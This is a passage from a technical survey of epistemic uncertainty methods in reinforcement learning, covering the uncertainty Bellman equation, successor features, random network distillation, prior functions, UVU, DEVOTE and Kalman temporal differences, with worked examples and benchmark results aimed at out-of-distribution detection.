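For Atari games, O'Donoghue and colleagues gave a deep Q-network a second output that learns $U$. They estimate the local uncertainty from the features $\phi(s)$ that the last hidden layer computes:

$$\nu(s,a) \propto \phi(s)^\top\big(\Phi_a^\top\Phi_a\big)^{-1}\phi(s)$$

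The rows of $\Phi_a$ are the features of the states in which the agent has taken action $a$. If every state had its own feature, the uncertainty estimate would be 1 divided by the number of visits. O'Donoghue and colleagues see an advantage in features learned for the task, because they can ignore irrelevant changes such as a new background. This is also a weakness for OOD detection, because an unfamiliar object gets a low uncertainty if the network maps it to familiar features.

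The paper calls the method a heuristic because Atari games break most of the assumptions behind it. The method still beat the usual way of exploring, which is to take occasional random actions, on 51 of 57 games. The median score was 79% of the human level for the ordinary network, 77% with a bonus for local uncertainty, and 95% with the learned $U$. When the targets for $U$ summed the local uncertainty over 150 steps, the median rose to 126%. The rewards still propagated one step at a time, so the gain came from propagating the uncertainty faster.

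### Why the equation gives only an upper bound

Suppose an action leads to room A or room B, each with a known probability of one half. The estimates of the two rooms' values have independent errors of variance 1, and there is no discounting. The action's value is the average of the two room values, and its variance is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, because independent errors partly cancel in an average. The uncertainty Bellman equation averages the two variances instead and gives 1.

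The factor $Q_{\max}^2$ further inflates O'Donoghue and colleagues' bound on the local uncertainty when the transition probabilities are uncertain. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and an episode has ten steps, $Q_{\max}$ is 10. Under standard priors, after 100 visits to a state with two possible successors, the bound is 0.01 for the reward and 2 for the transition.

Zhou and colleagues removed the second excess in 2020 by using the estimated values of the next states instead of the largest possible one. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, removed the first as well. With known rewards, and with the same assumptions about independence and no return to earlier states, they prove that the variance of the value exactly satisfies

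$$U(s) = \gamma^2\big[w(s) - g(s)\big] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s')\big]$$

Zhou and colleagues' local term $w$ is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the transition probabilities, with every next state held at its average value. The correction $g$ measures how much the errors in the next states' values differ from one another:

$$g(s) = \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\text{Var}_{s'}\big(V^p(s') - \bar V(s')\big)\Big]$$

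Here $V^p$ is the value function in one plausible environment $p$, and $\bar V$ is the average over all of them. In the example with two rooms, $w$ is 0 because the agent knows the probabilities, and $g$ is 0.5. The local term is therefore −0.5, and the equation gives the correct value, $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$. The local term can be negative, unlike a variance, because it accounts for the cancellation.

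Luis and colleagues say the gap $g$ is zero only if no epistemic uncertainty is left or if the environment and the policy are both deterministic. But their formula also gives zero if rooms A and B both lead to the same unexplored room C, because the values of A and B then share the same error and the errors do not cancel.

In a small example with two unknown probabilities, the older bound overestimated the variance by about 36%. The exact equation can also produce negative variances when its assumptions fail, so Luis and colleagues usually set negative local terms to zero, which brings back some of the overestimate. For the two rooms, this would make the result 1 again.

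### Experiments with the exact equation

Luis and colleagues tested whether the tighter estimate helps an agent explore. Their agent chose the policy with the highest sum of estimated value and a multiple of its standard deviation. On Deep Sea, it found the distant reward sooner than the same agent with the older bound. Deep Sea is deterministic in this version, but the agent's model allows for random transitions, so the correction still matters. In a grid of seven connected rooms, where 5% of moves don't go as intended, the agent using the exact equation again lost the least reward while learning. The theory assumes that an agent never returns to an earlier state, which this grid allows.

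The advantage was smaller with neural networks. On a pendulum task, the exact equation did better than the older bound at all three noise levels, but an agent that averaged its ensemble's values and used no uncertainty bonus also performed well. Luis and colleagues say these results do not support broad claims.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) report in a longer follow-up, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, that estimates of the term $w$ were often around 0.001, which made it hard to train a network on them. The term depends on the ensemble's average value function. If one member's values rise to the right and another's fall, the average can be flat, which makes $w$ near zero even though the members disagree. They replaced $w$ with the ensemble's disagreement about the value of the current state and action.

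This disagreement already includes uncertainty from later steps, so propagating it counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. In the chain, if the disagreement equals the true value variance, the propagation rule gives 0.81 for $s_3$, 1.32 for $s_2$ and 1.62 for $s_1$, while the true variances are 1, 0.82 and 0.67. The rule reverses the order and gives the lowest score to $s_3$, the state with a single record.

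The substitute nevertheless worked well for choosing actions. It performed best overall on six control tasks with rare rewards. On twelve offline datasets, where the agent subtracted the uncertainty instead of adding it, it scored 70.2 on average, compared with 66.8, 68.7 and 79.3 for three earlier methods that also learn a model of the environment. So a quantity can be useful for training a policy even if it would rank states badly in a detector.

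### The objection from posterior sampling

Some agents explore by *posterior sampling*. At the start of an episode, the agent draws one value function from its posterior, then takes the actions that have the highest value under it. *Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018) proves that propagating variance correctly is neither sufficient nor necessary for posterior sampling to work.

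Their example is a tree in which the agent has to choose "up" $L$ times in a row to reach the only reward. Choosing "down" ends the episode, and which button means "up" varies from state to state. Before the agent has found the reward, it has no reason to expect more from one action than from the other. Suppose it draws the value of every action independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same number. In each state, "up" then comes out ahead at most half the time, and the probability of $L$ correct choices in a row is at most

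$$2^{-L}$$

That is no better than choosing actions at random. The bound doesn't depend on the variances. If the value of "up" has a standard deviation of 100 and the value of "down" is known to be 0, the draw for "up" is still negative half the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues' Atari agent draws its values independently in this way, and their method did no better than random choices on the tree in Janz and colleagues' experiments.

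Correct variances aren't necessary either, because posterior sampling depends only on which action has the highest value in each draw. Doubling every value in every draw would quadruple all the variances without changing which actions are chosen.

Oren and colleagues point out that the objection doesn't apply to agents that add a multiple of the standard deviation to the estimated value. In the tree, such an agent prefers "up" in every state along the path because "up" leads to greater uncertainty. Janz and colleagues themselves call the propagation of uncertainty desirable for these methods. Oren and colleagues combined the uncertainty Bellman equation with a search that also adds up uncertainty along the imagined moves. On Deep Sea, this combination needed fewer steps than the learned uncertainty alone. When agents had to learn the environment's dynamics, the version without the search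 solved a size-40 grid in only two of five runs and a size-50 grid in none.

### Successor features

Posterior sampling needs draws in which the values of connected states rise and fall together. Janz and colleagues obtain them by separating what the agent will encounter from what it is worth. They describe each state and action by a list of features $\phi$ and assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights $w$. The *successor features* $\psi$ are the discounted sum of the features that the agent expects to encounter under its policy:

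$$\psi(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s',a')\big] \qquad\qquad Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^\top w$$

The Successor Uncertainties model estimates the weights $w$ by Bayesian regression on the observed rewards. If their posterior covariance is $\Sigma_w$, the variance of a value is $\psi^\top \Sigma_w \psi$, and the covariance of two values is $\psi_1^\top \Sigma_w \psi_2$.

If each state of the chain has its own feature, the successor features of $s_1$ are $(1, 0.9, 0.81)$ and those of $s_3$ are $(0, 0, 1)$. With reward variances of 0.01, 0.01 and 1, the variance at $s_1$ is $0.01 + 0.0081 + 0.6561 \approx 0.67$, the same as before. But the model also gives a correlation of 0.99 between the values of $s_1$ and $s_3$. A draw with a high value at the end of the chain therefore has a high value at the start too, so the agent keeps going.

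On the tree, Successor Uncertainties learned the best policy even for large $L$. So did Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble whose name refers to resampling, but it took about 25 times as much computation. Janz and colleagues also compared the methods on 49 Atari games:

| Method | Median score, human = 1 | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Successor Uncertainties | 2.09 | 78% |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 1.60 | 67% |
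| Uncertainty Bellman equation | 1.07 | 51% |
| Deep Q-network with random exploration | 1.00 | 49% |

The advantage doesn't extend to every game that is hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, Successor Uncertainties scored 0, while the uncertainty Bellman equation scored 499 and Bootstrapped DQN 100.

Janz and colleagues acknowledge that their model can underestimate value uncertainty because it treats the estimated transition probabilities as exact. Suppose an action has led to room A once and never to room B, and the agent knows that A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. The model treats A as the certain outcome and assigns almost no uncertainty to the action's value, even though a single try is weak evidence of how likely each room is. The local term of O'Donoghue and colleagues does include uncertainty about transitions, but exaggerates it.

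### What carries over to detection

A detector for unfamiliar situations needs a score for each state or action. It doesn't have to draw a policy from a posterior, so the $2^{-L}$ bound is not a reason to avoid using propagated variance as the score. The detector can use the variance of each value and ignore the correlations between states. Correlations matter only for questions about several values at once, such as whether the agent can tell which of two actions is better. If both actions lead to the same unexplored room, both values may be very uncertain while the difference between them is well known.

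The more important result is the proof that an agent exploring by posterior sampling can do well even with wrong variances. The Atari results for Successor Uncertainties are therefore weak evidence of how well its variances would work in a detector. Doubling every variance would not harm a detector either, because the ranking of states would stay the same. Errors that differ from state to state would harm it, and ignoring uncertainty about transitions causes such errors, because the score would be too low where the agent has rarely seen what its actions do.

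Whether a detector should use local or value uncertainty depends on what it should warn about. Suppose the agent has left a state a thousand times, but that state leads to three states in a row with a local variance of 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.9, the familiar state has a value variance of about 2.0. An unfamiliar state just before the end of an episode, also with a local variance of 1, has a value variance of only 1. Local uncertainty is the better score for finding unfamiliar states, because value uncertainty ranks the familiar state higher. That ranking is right if the detector should warn that the outcome is uncertain, and the warning comes while the agent can still turn back.

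### The uncertainty estimate has a moving target too

The table of value variances for the chain started from the end, which is possible only if the agent knows the whole chain. A network has to learn $U$ from recorded transitions. O'Donoghue and colleagues train theirs on the bootstrapped target $\nu(s,a) + \gamma^2 U(s',a')$. If all estimates start at 0 and every state updates at once, the chain's uncertainties develop as follows:

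| Round | $U(s_1)$ | $U(s_2)$ | $U(s_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1 |

For two rounds, $s_1$ looks almost perfectly safe. A learned variance that starts at zero is misleadingly low until updates have carried the uncertainty back from the end of the chain, whereas the disagreement of an ensemble with independent targets can start high and fall.

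Because the discount factor is squared, this error fades faster than an error in the values. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an episode that never ends, it takes 35 perfect rounds to halve, compared with 69 for the values. But the local uncertainty keeps changing as the agent collects data. If the agent visits $s_3$ another 99 times, the correct variance at $s_1$ drops from 0.67 to about 0.02, but the estimate at $s_1$ stays at the old figure until the change has propagated. The policy also changes, which alters which later states' uncertainty should be counted.

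Researchers stabilize these estimates with the same tools they use for values. Luis and colleagues compute the targets of their variance network from a lagged copy of that network. O'Donoghue and colleagues stop the training signal for $U$ from altering the layers that $U$ shares with the values, so that changes in $U$ don't disturb the values. Successor features also have a bootstrapped target, as does the network that Zanger and colleagues compare with a fixed random one. The features in Successor Uncertainties also change during training, so Janz and colleagues give old data less weight.

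A learned variance is also a network's prediction, so it may be wrong in states unlike the training data, where its accuracy matters most for detection. Oren and colleagues guard against this by bounding the learned uncertainty with a separate measure of novelty.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the moving target can also make the networks trained on it less able to learn. Their agent explored a U-shaped maze without rewards, guided by a network that propagates local uncertainty back from later states. Uncertainty fell in the places the agent visited, which changed the network's targets. Over time, a growing share of neurons became nearly inactive, and exploration stalled. Regularly moving the weights part of the way towards fresh random values kept the neurons active and let the agent reach more of the maze. Diaz-Bone and colleagues applied these partial resets to both the uncertainty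 network and the exploration policy, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two had lost its ability to learn. They did not reset the network that estimates ordinary rewards, because its target doesn't contain the changing uncertainty.

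## Measuring uncertainty against a fixed random function

A value network's error is hard to measure because nobody knows the true value function, and the bootstrapped targets that stand in for it keep changing. Several methods therefore train a separate network to reproduce the outputs of a *fixed random network*, a neural network whose random weights stay frozen. These outputs mean nothing for the task, but they never change and can be computed for any state, including states the agent has never visited. The trained network learns from the agent's data, so a large error suggests that the data did not cover the input. Papers often call the fixed random network a "target network", but that is also the usual name for a lagged copy of the value network, which changes during training.

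### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced the simplest version, known as RND, to help agents explore. The fixed random network $f$ turns an observation $x$ into a list of numbers. A predictor $\hat f$ trains on the observations the agent has collected, and its squared error serves as a novelty score:

$$e(x) = \|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2$$

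In a test with handwritten digits, the predictor was trained on images of zeros mixed with a varying number of images of one other digit. Its error on new images of that other digit was smaller when the training data contained more examples of it.

A prediction can be wrong because there is too little data, the right answer is random, the model cannot represent the answer, or training has not found the best fit. Only errors from too little data indicate that an input is unfamiliar. RND eliminates errors from randomness because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same input. If the predictor has the same architecture as the fixed network, it can also represent the right answer. Imperfect training can still cause errors.

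The difference matters in Montezuma's Revenge, which sometimes repeats the agent's last action at random. Burda and colleagues rewarded one agent for errors in predicting the next observation. It eventually moved back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict which side of the boundary it would land on. That agent scored 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus.

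RND's labels don't depend on the learner's own predictions, but they can still change. The target network's frozen weights can't adapt to the scale of the input, so Burda and colleagues rescale each observation using a running mean and standard deviation. When these statistics change, the label of an old observation changes too.

A predictor could also learn to copy the fixed network everywhere, which would make unfamiliar states look familiar. Burda and colleagues take the digit experiment as evidence that ordinary training doesn't teach the predictor to copy the network that broadly. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) still lists as serious drawbacks of RND that its signal fades over time and that it is sensitive to how the random network is initialized.

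RND is closely related to ensemble disagreement. In the earlier neural tangent kernel example, one network started with outputs of 1 at the training input and 2 at a new input, and another started at 0 and −2. After both had learned the same label, they differed by 3.5 at the new input. Suppose instead that the first network stays frozen and the second learns to copy its output at the training input. The second network's output rises from 0 to 1 at the training input and from −2 to −1.5 at the new input. The frozen network still outputs 2 at the new input, so the error is 3.5, the same as the disagreement between the two trained networks.

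Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error of RND equals the variance of an ensemble trained on fixed labels. If these networks have $K$ outputs, the error averaged over those outputs has the same distribution as the variance measured from $K+1$ separate networks. Zanger and colleagues also construct a different fixed function for which the errors follow a Bayesian posterior. One network's outputs can replace separate networks here because infinitely wide networks don't learn features. At practical widths, shared layers may make the outputs' errors more alike.

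The equivalence holds for regression on fixed labels, so RND measures local uncertainty. In the three-state chain with no recorded transition out of $s_3$, the predictor can match the fixed network exactly at $s_1$, even though the value of $s_1$ depends on the missing reward. Burda and colleagues carry the novelty signal back to earlier states by training a value function on the novelty bonuses. But the bonuses shrink as the agent explores, so this value function has moving targets too.

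The agent still failed to plan exploration over long periods. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, it has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of opening nearer doors for an immediate reward, and it rarely did.

### Adding a random function to each ensemble member

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the fixed random network part of the prediction. Each ensemble member $k$ predicts the sum of a trainable network $f_k$ and its own fixed random network $p_k$, called a *prior function*. Training adjusts $f_k$ until the sum fits the labels.

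Suppose the label at a training input is 10, and two members' prior functions give 3 and −2 there. The trainable parts learn 7 and 12, so both members predict 10. At a distant input, the prior functions give −4 and 5. If the trainable parts still output 7 and 12, the members predict 3 and 17. The members therefore disagree away from the data, unless the trainable parts happen to cancel the prior functions there too.

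The members of a plain ensemble differ only in their random starting weights, which may not be enough to create such disagreement. Osband and colleagues trained small networks on eleven points along a line, ten labeled 0 and the last labeled 5. The plain ensemble showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. Training each member on resampled data created uncertainty beyond the point labeled 5, but almost none on the other side, because every resampled dataset contained only zeros there. Resampling has the same problem when an agent has never received a reward, because every resampled dataset then contains only zero rewards.

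For linear models with Gaussian noise and fixed labels, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this method gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Each member needs a random draw from the prior, random noise added to its labels, and a penalty on the size of its trainable part. If the prior and the noise both have variance 1 and there are 99 observations of one quantity, each member predicts the sum of its 99 noisy labels and its prior draw, divided by 100. These predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1, as Bayes' rule requires. Without the added label noise, it would be only 0.01. Prior functions therefore preserve uncertainty where data are missing, but they aren't enough to give the right amount elsewhere.

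### Why dropout does not become more certain

Osband and colleagues also explain why the spread of dropout predictions can fail to shrink as data accumulate. Dropout training minimizes an average loss over the dataset. If every example appears a thousand times instead of once, the average stays the same, so the best weights and the spread of the predictions do too. This assumes that the dropout rate and regularization stay fixed, and Osband and colleagues call the result somewhat contrived.

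A simple model shows how the spread behaves. It estimates one average by adding up $d$ weights, each of which dropout keeps with probability $p$. After training, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its predictions satisfy

$$\sigma = \mu\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{dp}}$$

With 100 weights and $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation is always a tenth of the mean. If the model predicts 10, the standard deviation is 1, whether the model was trained on ten observations or a million. If the observations average 0, the standard deviation is 0, even after only one observation. Used as a novelty score for values, the standard deviation would rate familiar states with high values as more novel than unfamiliar states with low values.

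All of this can happen even when the target is fixed. A later variant of dropout learns the dropout rate from the data. Osband and colleagues accept this as an improvement, but nothing guarantees how fast the spread shrinks.

### Prior functions in value learning

Bootstrapping adds a different problem for methods that learn a distribution over values. Suppose an agent is uncertain about the value $Y$ of $s_2$ and trains its distribution for the value $X$ of $s_1$ to match it. Leaving $s_1$ earns nothing, and there is no discounting. If the algorithm draws $X$ and $Y$ independently, the expected squared difference is

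$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2] = (\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2 + \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2$$

Training can lower this loss by reducing $\sigma_X$ to zero, which makes the agent certain about $s_1$ while it is still uncertain about $s_2$. Osband and colleagues note that most methods of this type used this loss.

Their ensemble avoids the problem with independent targets, which carry disagreement back to earlier states. Member $k$ uses its own prior function in both the target and the estimate, and takes the trainable part of the target from a lagged copy $f_k^-$:

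$$\Big(r + \gamma\max_{a'}\,[f_k^- + p_k](s',a') - [f_k+p_k](s,a)\Big)^2$$

Osband and colleagues tested this on grids like Deep Sea, with sizes up to 60 and ensembles of 20 networks. Only the ensemble with prior functions scaled to the larger grids, and its learning time rose roughly with the cube of the grid size. Penalizing the weights for moving away from their random starting values worked much less well. In a second task, the agent had to swing up a pole hanging from a cart and received a reward only when the pole stood upright near the center. Only the agent with prior functions earned any reward. If the prior functions were too small, it learned to stand still, and if they were large, it took longer to unlearn them. These tests show that prior functions create disagreement that is useful for exploration, but the tests don't measure whether that disagreement separates familiar from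 unfamiliar states.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) replaces the ensemble members with one network that takes a random number or vector $z$, the *epistemic index*, as an additional input. Each value of $z$ gives a different plausible function, so the spread over $z$ measures epistemic uncertainty. The paper's main example, the *epinet*, is a small network attached to a large conventional one. Its inputs are $z$ and some of the large network's features, and it has a trainable part and a fixed random part. In linear regression, this design can reproduce the exact Bayesian answer.

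If the fixed part also receives only learned features, an unfamiliar input with the same features as a familiar one gets the same uncertainty estimate. In *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), the fixed part receives the raw input, so its output can still differ between the two.

### A random network as a value function

*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (UVU), the 2025 method of Zanger and colleagues, extends RND from local uncertainty to value uncertainty. The predictor still has to reproduce a fixed random network $g$, but it learns through bootstrapping. For each recorded transition, and with the next action $a'$ chosen by the policy under evaluation, UVU computes an artificial reward:

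$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\,g(s',a')$$

Rearranging gives $g(s,a) = r_g + \gamma\,g(s',a')$, which is the Bellman equation. So $g$ is a correct value function for the artificial reward. The learner $u$ trains on $r_g + \gamma\,u(s',a')$, and its squared difference from $g$ is the uncertainty score. Substituting the definition of $r_g$ shows what this target contains:

$$r_g + \gamma\,u(s',a') = g(s,a) + \gamma\,\big[u(s',a') - g(s',a')\big]$$

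The target is the correct value, $g(s,a)$, plus the learner's discounted error at the next state. If the learner has no error at any possible next state, the target is exactly $g(s,a)$, even when the next state is random. If it has an error there that no data can correct, the discounted error becomes part of the target for $(s,a)$.

Suppose $g$ gives 0.5, −1 and 2 for the three states of the chain, $\gamma = 0.9$, and $u$ starts at 0. The artificial rewards are 1.4, −2.8 and 2. The table shows the error $u - g$ at $s_1$ and the error of an RND predictor that fits each recorded state exactly.

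| After sweep | UVU, complete data | UVU, no record of leaving $s_3$ | RND, either dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.62 | −1.62 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.62 | 0 |

When the record is missing, $u$ keeps an error of −2 at $s_3$. Discounting it twice gives −1.62 at $s_1$, which correctly indicates that the value of $s_1$ is uncertain. After two sweeps, however, the error at $s_1$ is the same with complete data. Because UVU has a bootstrapped target, its score before convergence can reflect unfinished learning, as can the disagreement of an ensemble with independent targets. The score can even grow at first, as it does here.

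The learner's temporal-difference errors help distinguish the two cases. Once $u$ has converged, these errors are zero on all recorded transitions, even if missing data keep $u$ from matching $g$. This check is weak in long tasks, because an error shared by consecutive states mostly cancels, as it does in TDU. Convergence of $u$ also doesn't prove that the network learning the real values has converged, because the two learn from different rewards.

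### When UVU matches an ensemble

When two ensemble members have independent targets, the reward they share cancels in the difference between them, so that difference follows the same rule as UVU's error. Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, half of UVU's expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of value functions. As with RND, a network with $M$ outputs corresponds to an ensemble of $M+1$ value functions.

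The proof assumes a fixed policy, a fixed dataset, very small training steps and no lagged copy. It also requires that training be stable, which is harder to ensure than in regression. In the notation of the neural tangent kernel, with recorded inputs $X$ and next inputs $X'$, the matrix

$$\Theta(X,X) - \gamma\,\Theta(X',X)$$

has to be positive definite. Roughly, a training step must change the estimate more than it changes the target. The earlier example with one weight, where the first state's value was $w$ and the second's $2w$, violates this condition. The expression equals $1 - 0.9\times 2 = -0.8$, so the errors grow. Zanger and colleagues point out that this reflects a real instability of temporal-difference learning and not just a limit of the theory.

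### Deciding which tasks to refuse

Zanger and colleagues tested UVU on a task in which rejecting unfamiliar problems can raise an agent's return. An agent in a small grid world must open a door of a given color. The agent that collected the data was competent when the right door was in the south or west wall, but followed a random network when it was in the north or east wall. The data contained most combinations of colors and layouts, so local novelty was not enough to reveal where the agent had acted randomly. At the start of each episode, the tested agent could reject four of six colors and then had to attempt one of the others. The table shows average returns for three grid sizes. The ensembles use prior functions.

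| How the agent chose what to reject | Size 5 | Size 7 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 4.58 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.66 | 2.25 |
| RND with local error added | 10.41 | 8.12 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 6.61 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 8.49 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 8.75 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.73 | 6.72 |

UVU did about as well as 35 separate networks, while ordinary RND did worse than random rejection. A network that learns to add up RND bonuses trains only on recorded transitions, so it never receives a bonus for an untried action. Adding the local RND error directly to the network's output largely fixed this problem.

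The returns are indirect evidence about detection, since they also depend on how well the agent performs the tasks it accepts. They come from the best-performing policy found during 100,000 training steps, so the experiment shows that UVU's scores can be useful at some point in training, but not that they are reliable throughout.

### How a prior function disturbs value learning

Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that prior functions can interfere with learning the values themselves. Their method, DEVOTE, starts from an epistemic neural network for values, $Q = f + g$, in which $g$ is fixed and both parts depend on the index $z$. Because $g$ appears in both the target and the estimate, the trainable part $f$ learns as if its reward were

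$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\,g(s',a',z) - g(s,a,z)$$

This is the real reward minus UVU's artificial reward. In the chain, leaving $s_1$ earns 0, but with the values of $g$ used above, $f$ has to learn from a reward of −1.4. Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe the difference as high-variance noise that bootstrapping spreads through the value estimates. It is noise in the sense that it varies irregularly from one transition to another and is unrelated to the task, but for a recorded transition with a fixed next action and index, it stays constant during training.

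DEVOTE separates the two learning problems by dividing $f$ into three networks. The base network $b$ learns the ordinary value and ignores $z$. The corrector $c$ learns to cancel $g$ on recorded states and actions. The residual network $h$ carries whatever the corrector fails to cancel back to earlier states. Each has its own error, in which a bar marks a lagged copy:

$$\delta_b = r + \gamma\,\bar b(s',a') - b(s,a)$$

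$$\delta_c = c(s,a,z) + g(s,a,z)$$

$$\delta_h = \gamma\,\big[g + \bar c + \bar h\big](s',a',z) - h(s,a,z)$$

Ordinary temporal-difference learning would minimize the square of the combined error, $\delta_b - \delta_c + \delta_h$. DEVOTE minimizes the sum of the separate squares, a loss that Diaz-Bone and colleagues call Temporal Uncertainty Difference (TUD). The two are related by

$$(\delta_b - \delta_c + \delta_h)^2 \le 3\,\big(\delta_b^2 + \delta_c^2 + \delta_h^2\big)$$

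If $\delta_b$ and $\delta_c$ are both 1 and $\delta_h$ is 0, the combined error is zero even though the base network and the corrector are both wrong. The separate loss is 2, so training keeps correcting both. The bound alone doesn't show that the two losses lead to the same values, but Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently flexible networks and fixed lagged copies, any solution that minimizes the TUD loss also minimizes the ordinary one.

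Only the corrector has a fixed target. The base and residual networks still learn by bootstrapping, so DEVOTE isolates the moving targets but does not eliminate them. At convergence, the part of the prediction that depends on $z$ is the expected discounted sum of what the corrector leaves uncorrected along the trajectory. In the chain where the data contain no transition out of $s_3$, an uncorrected amount of 2 at $s_3$ contributes 1.62 at $s_1$, the same size as UVU's error.

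For exploration, DEVOTE uses the absolute value of the residuals so that positive and negative ones can't cancel. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found this more effective, but it can exaggerate uncertainty over long trajectories, just as adding up standard deviations can.

### Missing uncertainty in ordinary regression

Ensembles have some weaknesses even when targets are fixed. Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained several models on a one-dimensional regression problem with fixed labels and data in three clusters. An ensemble of ten networks became confident in the gaps between the clusters, although its predictions there were inaccurate. Adding ordinary random networks as prior functions didn't help, because their outputs were almost straight lines over the whole range. A trainable network that cancels a straight line at two clusters can easily cancel it between them as well.

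The proposed alternative is a fixed function made of many cosine waves with random frequencies. A *length scale* $\ell$ controls how quickly the function varies. When $\ell$ is small, the trainable network can't cancel the function in a gap between clusters just by fitting the clusters around it. With this prior, the uncertainty between the clusters remained.

They then used eight standard regression datasets, sorted each by one input variable and held out the middle third as OOD inputs. The AUROC here counts only OOD inputs with unusually large prediction errors. The correlation is between the uncertainty and the error size on all test inputs.

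| Method | Average AUROC | Average correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with resampled data | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary random networks as priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine priors, $\ell = 0.5$ | 0.802 | 0.191 |
| Cosine priors, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The method that best detected unfamiliar inputs had the uncertainty estimates that correlated least with error, and the plain ensemble had those that correlated most. This is possibly because the methods with priors computed uncertainty without using the labels, so their estimates couldn't reflect which labels were hard to predict. Paplhám and colleagues found a similar separation between OOD detection and avoidable error in image classification.

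### Testing the scores on a fixed policy

To test the TUD loss under bootstrapping, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a partly trained policy for swinging up a pole on a cart. They trained only the value networks, for two million steps, with either the ordinary loss or the TUD loss. They created 120 test states by varying the pole's speed in six configurations of the cart and pole. They classed the third of these states most similar to those the policy visited as familiar, and the least similar third as OOD. For each state, they used the average return of 16 simulated runs as the reference value.

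At every length scale from 0.5 to 10, uncertainty from the TUD loss separated OOD from familiar states better than uncertainty from the ordinary loss, and it correlated more closely with the error in the value. The ordinary loss produced nearly the same uncertainty everywhere and slightly overestimated the values. With a simulated running robot, the TUD loss improved both measures only for length scales of 2.5 or more. Values in rarely visited states remained inaccurate with both losses, even when the uncertainty estimates improved.

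This is among the more direct tests of value uncertainty because it checks the scores themselves and keeps the policy fixed. But it compares only two ways of training the same kind of network, so it doesn't show whether DEVOTE detects unfamiliar states better than UVU or a plain ensemble. It also defines OOD by how often the policy visits similar states. Because that is a local property, the corrector's leftover alone, which is close to an RND error, might do as well without any bootstrapping.

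The length scale is also difficult to choose. Diaz-Bone and colleagues selected it separately for each environment after trial runs. In exploration tests, a value of 1 worked best in a two-dimensional maze and 7.5 worked best for the running robot. A safety detector would need a suitable value before it encounters the unfamiliar states that could show whether the value is right.

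## Tracking a value function that keeps changing

The reward in a recorded transition never changes, like the outputs of a fixed random network, but it also carries information about the values. One family of methods therefore treats the reward as a measurement and estimates the unknown values from it.

### The reward as the data

Rearranging the Bellman equation gives $r = Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$ when the next state and action are certain, so a reward measures the difference between a value and the discounted value that follows it. Engel's Gaussian process temporal differences combines these measurements with a Gaussian process, a prior under which the values of any set of states follow a joint Gaussian distribution.

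Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Kalman Temporal Differences*, extend this to values that change over time. They use the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is the vector $\theta$ of the value function's parameters:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} + v_i$$

$$r_i = Q_{\theta_i}(s_i,a_i) - \gamma\,Q_{\theta_i}(s_{i+1},a_{i+1}) + n_i$$

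The first line is the assumption that the true parameters take a small random step $v_i$, called *process noise*, between observations. The second line links the parameters to the observed reward, with noise $n_i$ of variance $\sigma^2$.

Suppose the value is a weighted sum of features $\phi$, and let $x = \phi(s_i,a_i) - \gamma\phi(s_{i+1},a_{i+1})$. The filter keeps an estimate $\hat\theta$ and a covariance matrix $P$, which describes how uncertain the parameters are and how their errors are related. At each transition it makes four calculations:

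$$P \leftarrow P + P_v \qquad\qquad K = \frac{Px}{x^\top P x + \sigma^2}$$

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + K\,(r - x^\top\hat\theta) \qquad\qquad P \leftarrow P - K x^\top P$$

The filter first adds the process-noise covariance $P_v$ to the uncertainty. It then moves each parameter estimate by an amount that depends on the gain $K$, and the uncertainty shrinks. The bracketed term $r - x^\top\hat\theta$ is the ordinary temporal-difference error. Ordinary temporal-difference learning treats the next state's value as known and corrects only the current state's value, whereas the filter treats both as unknown. With $P_v = 0$, the calculation is the same as Engel's method.

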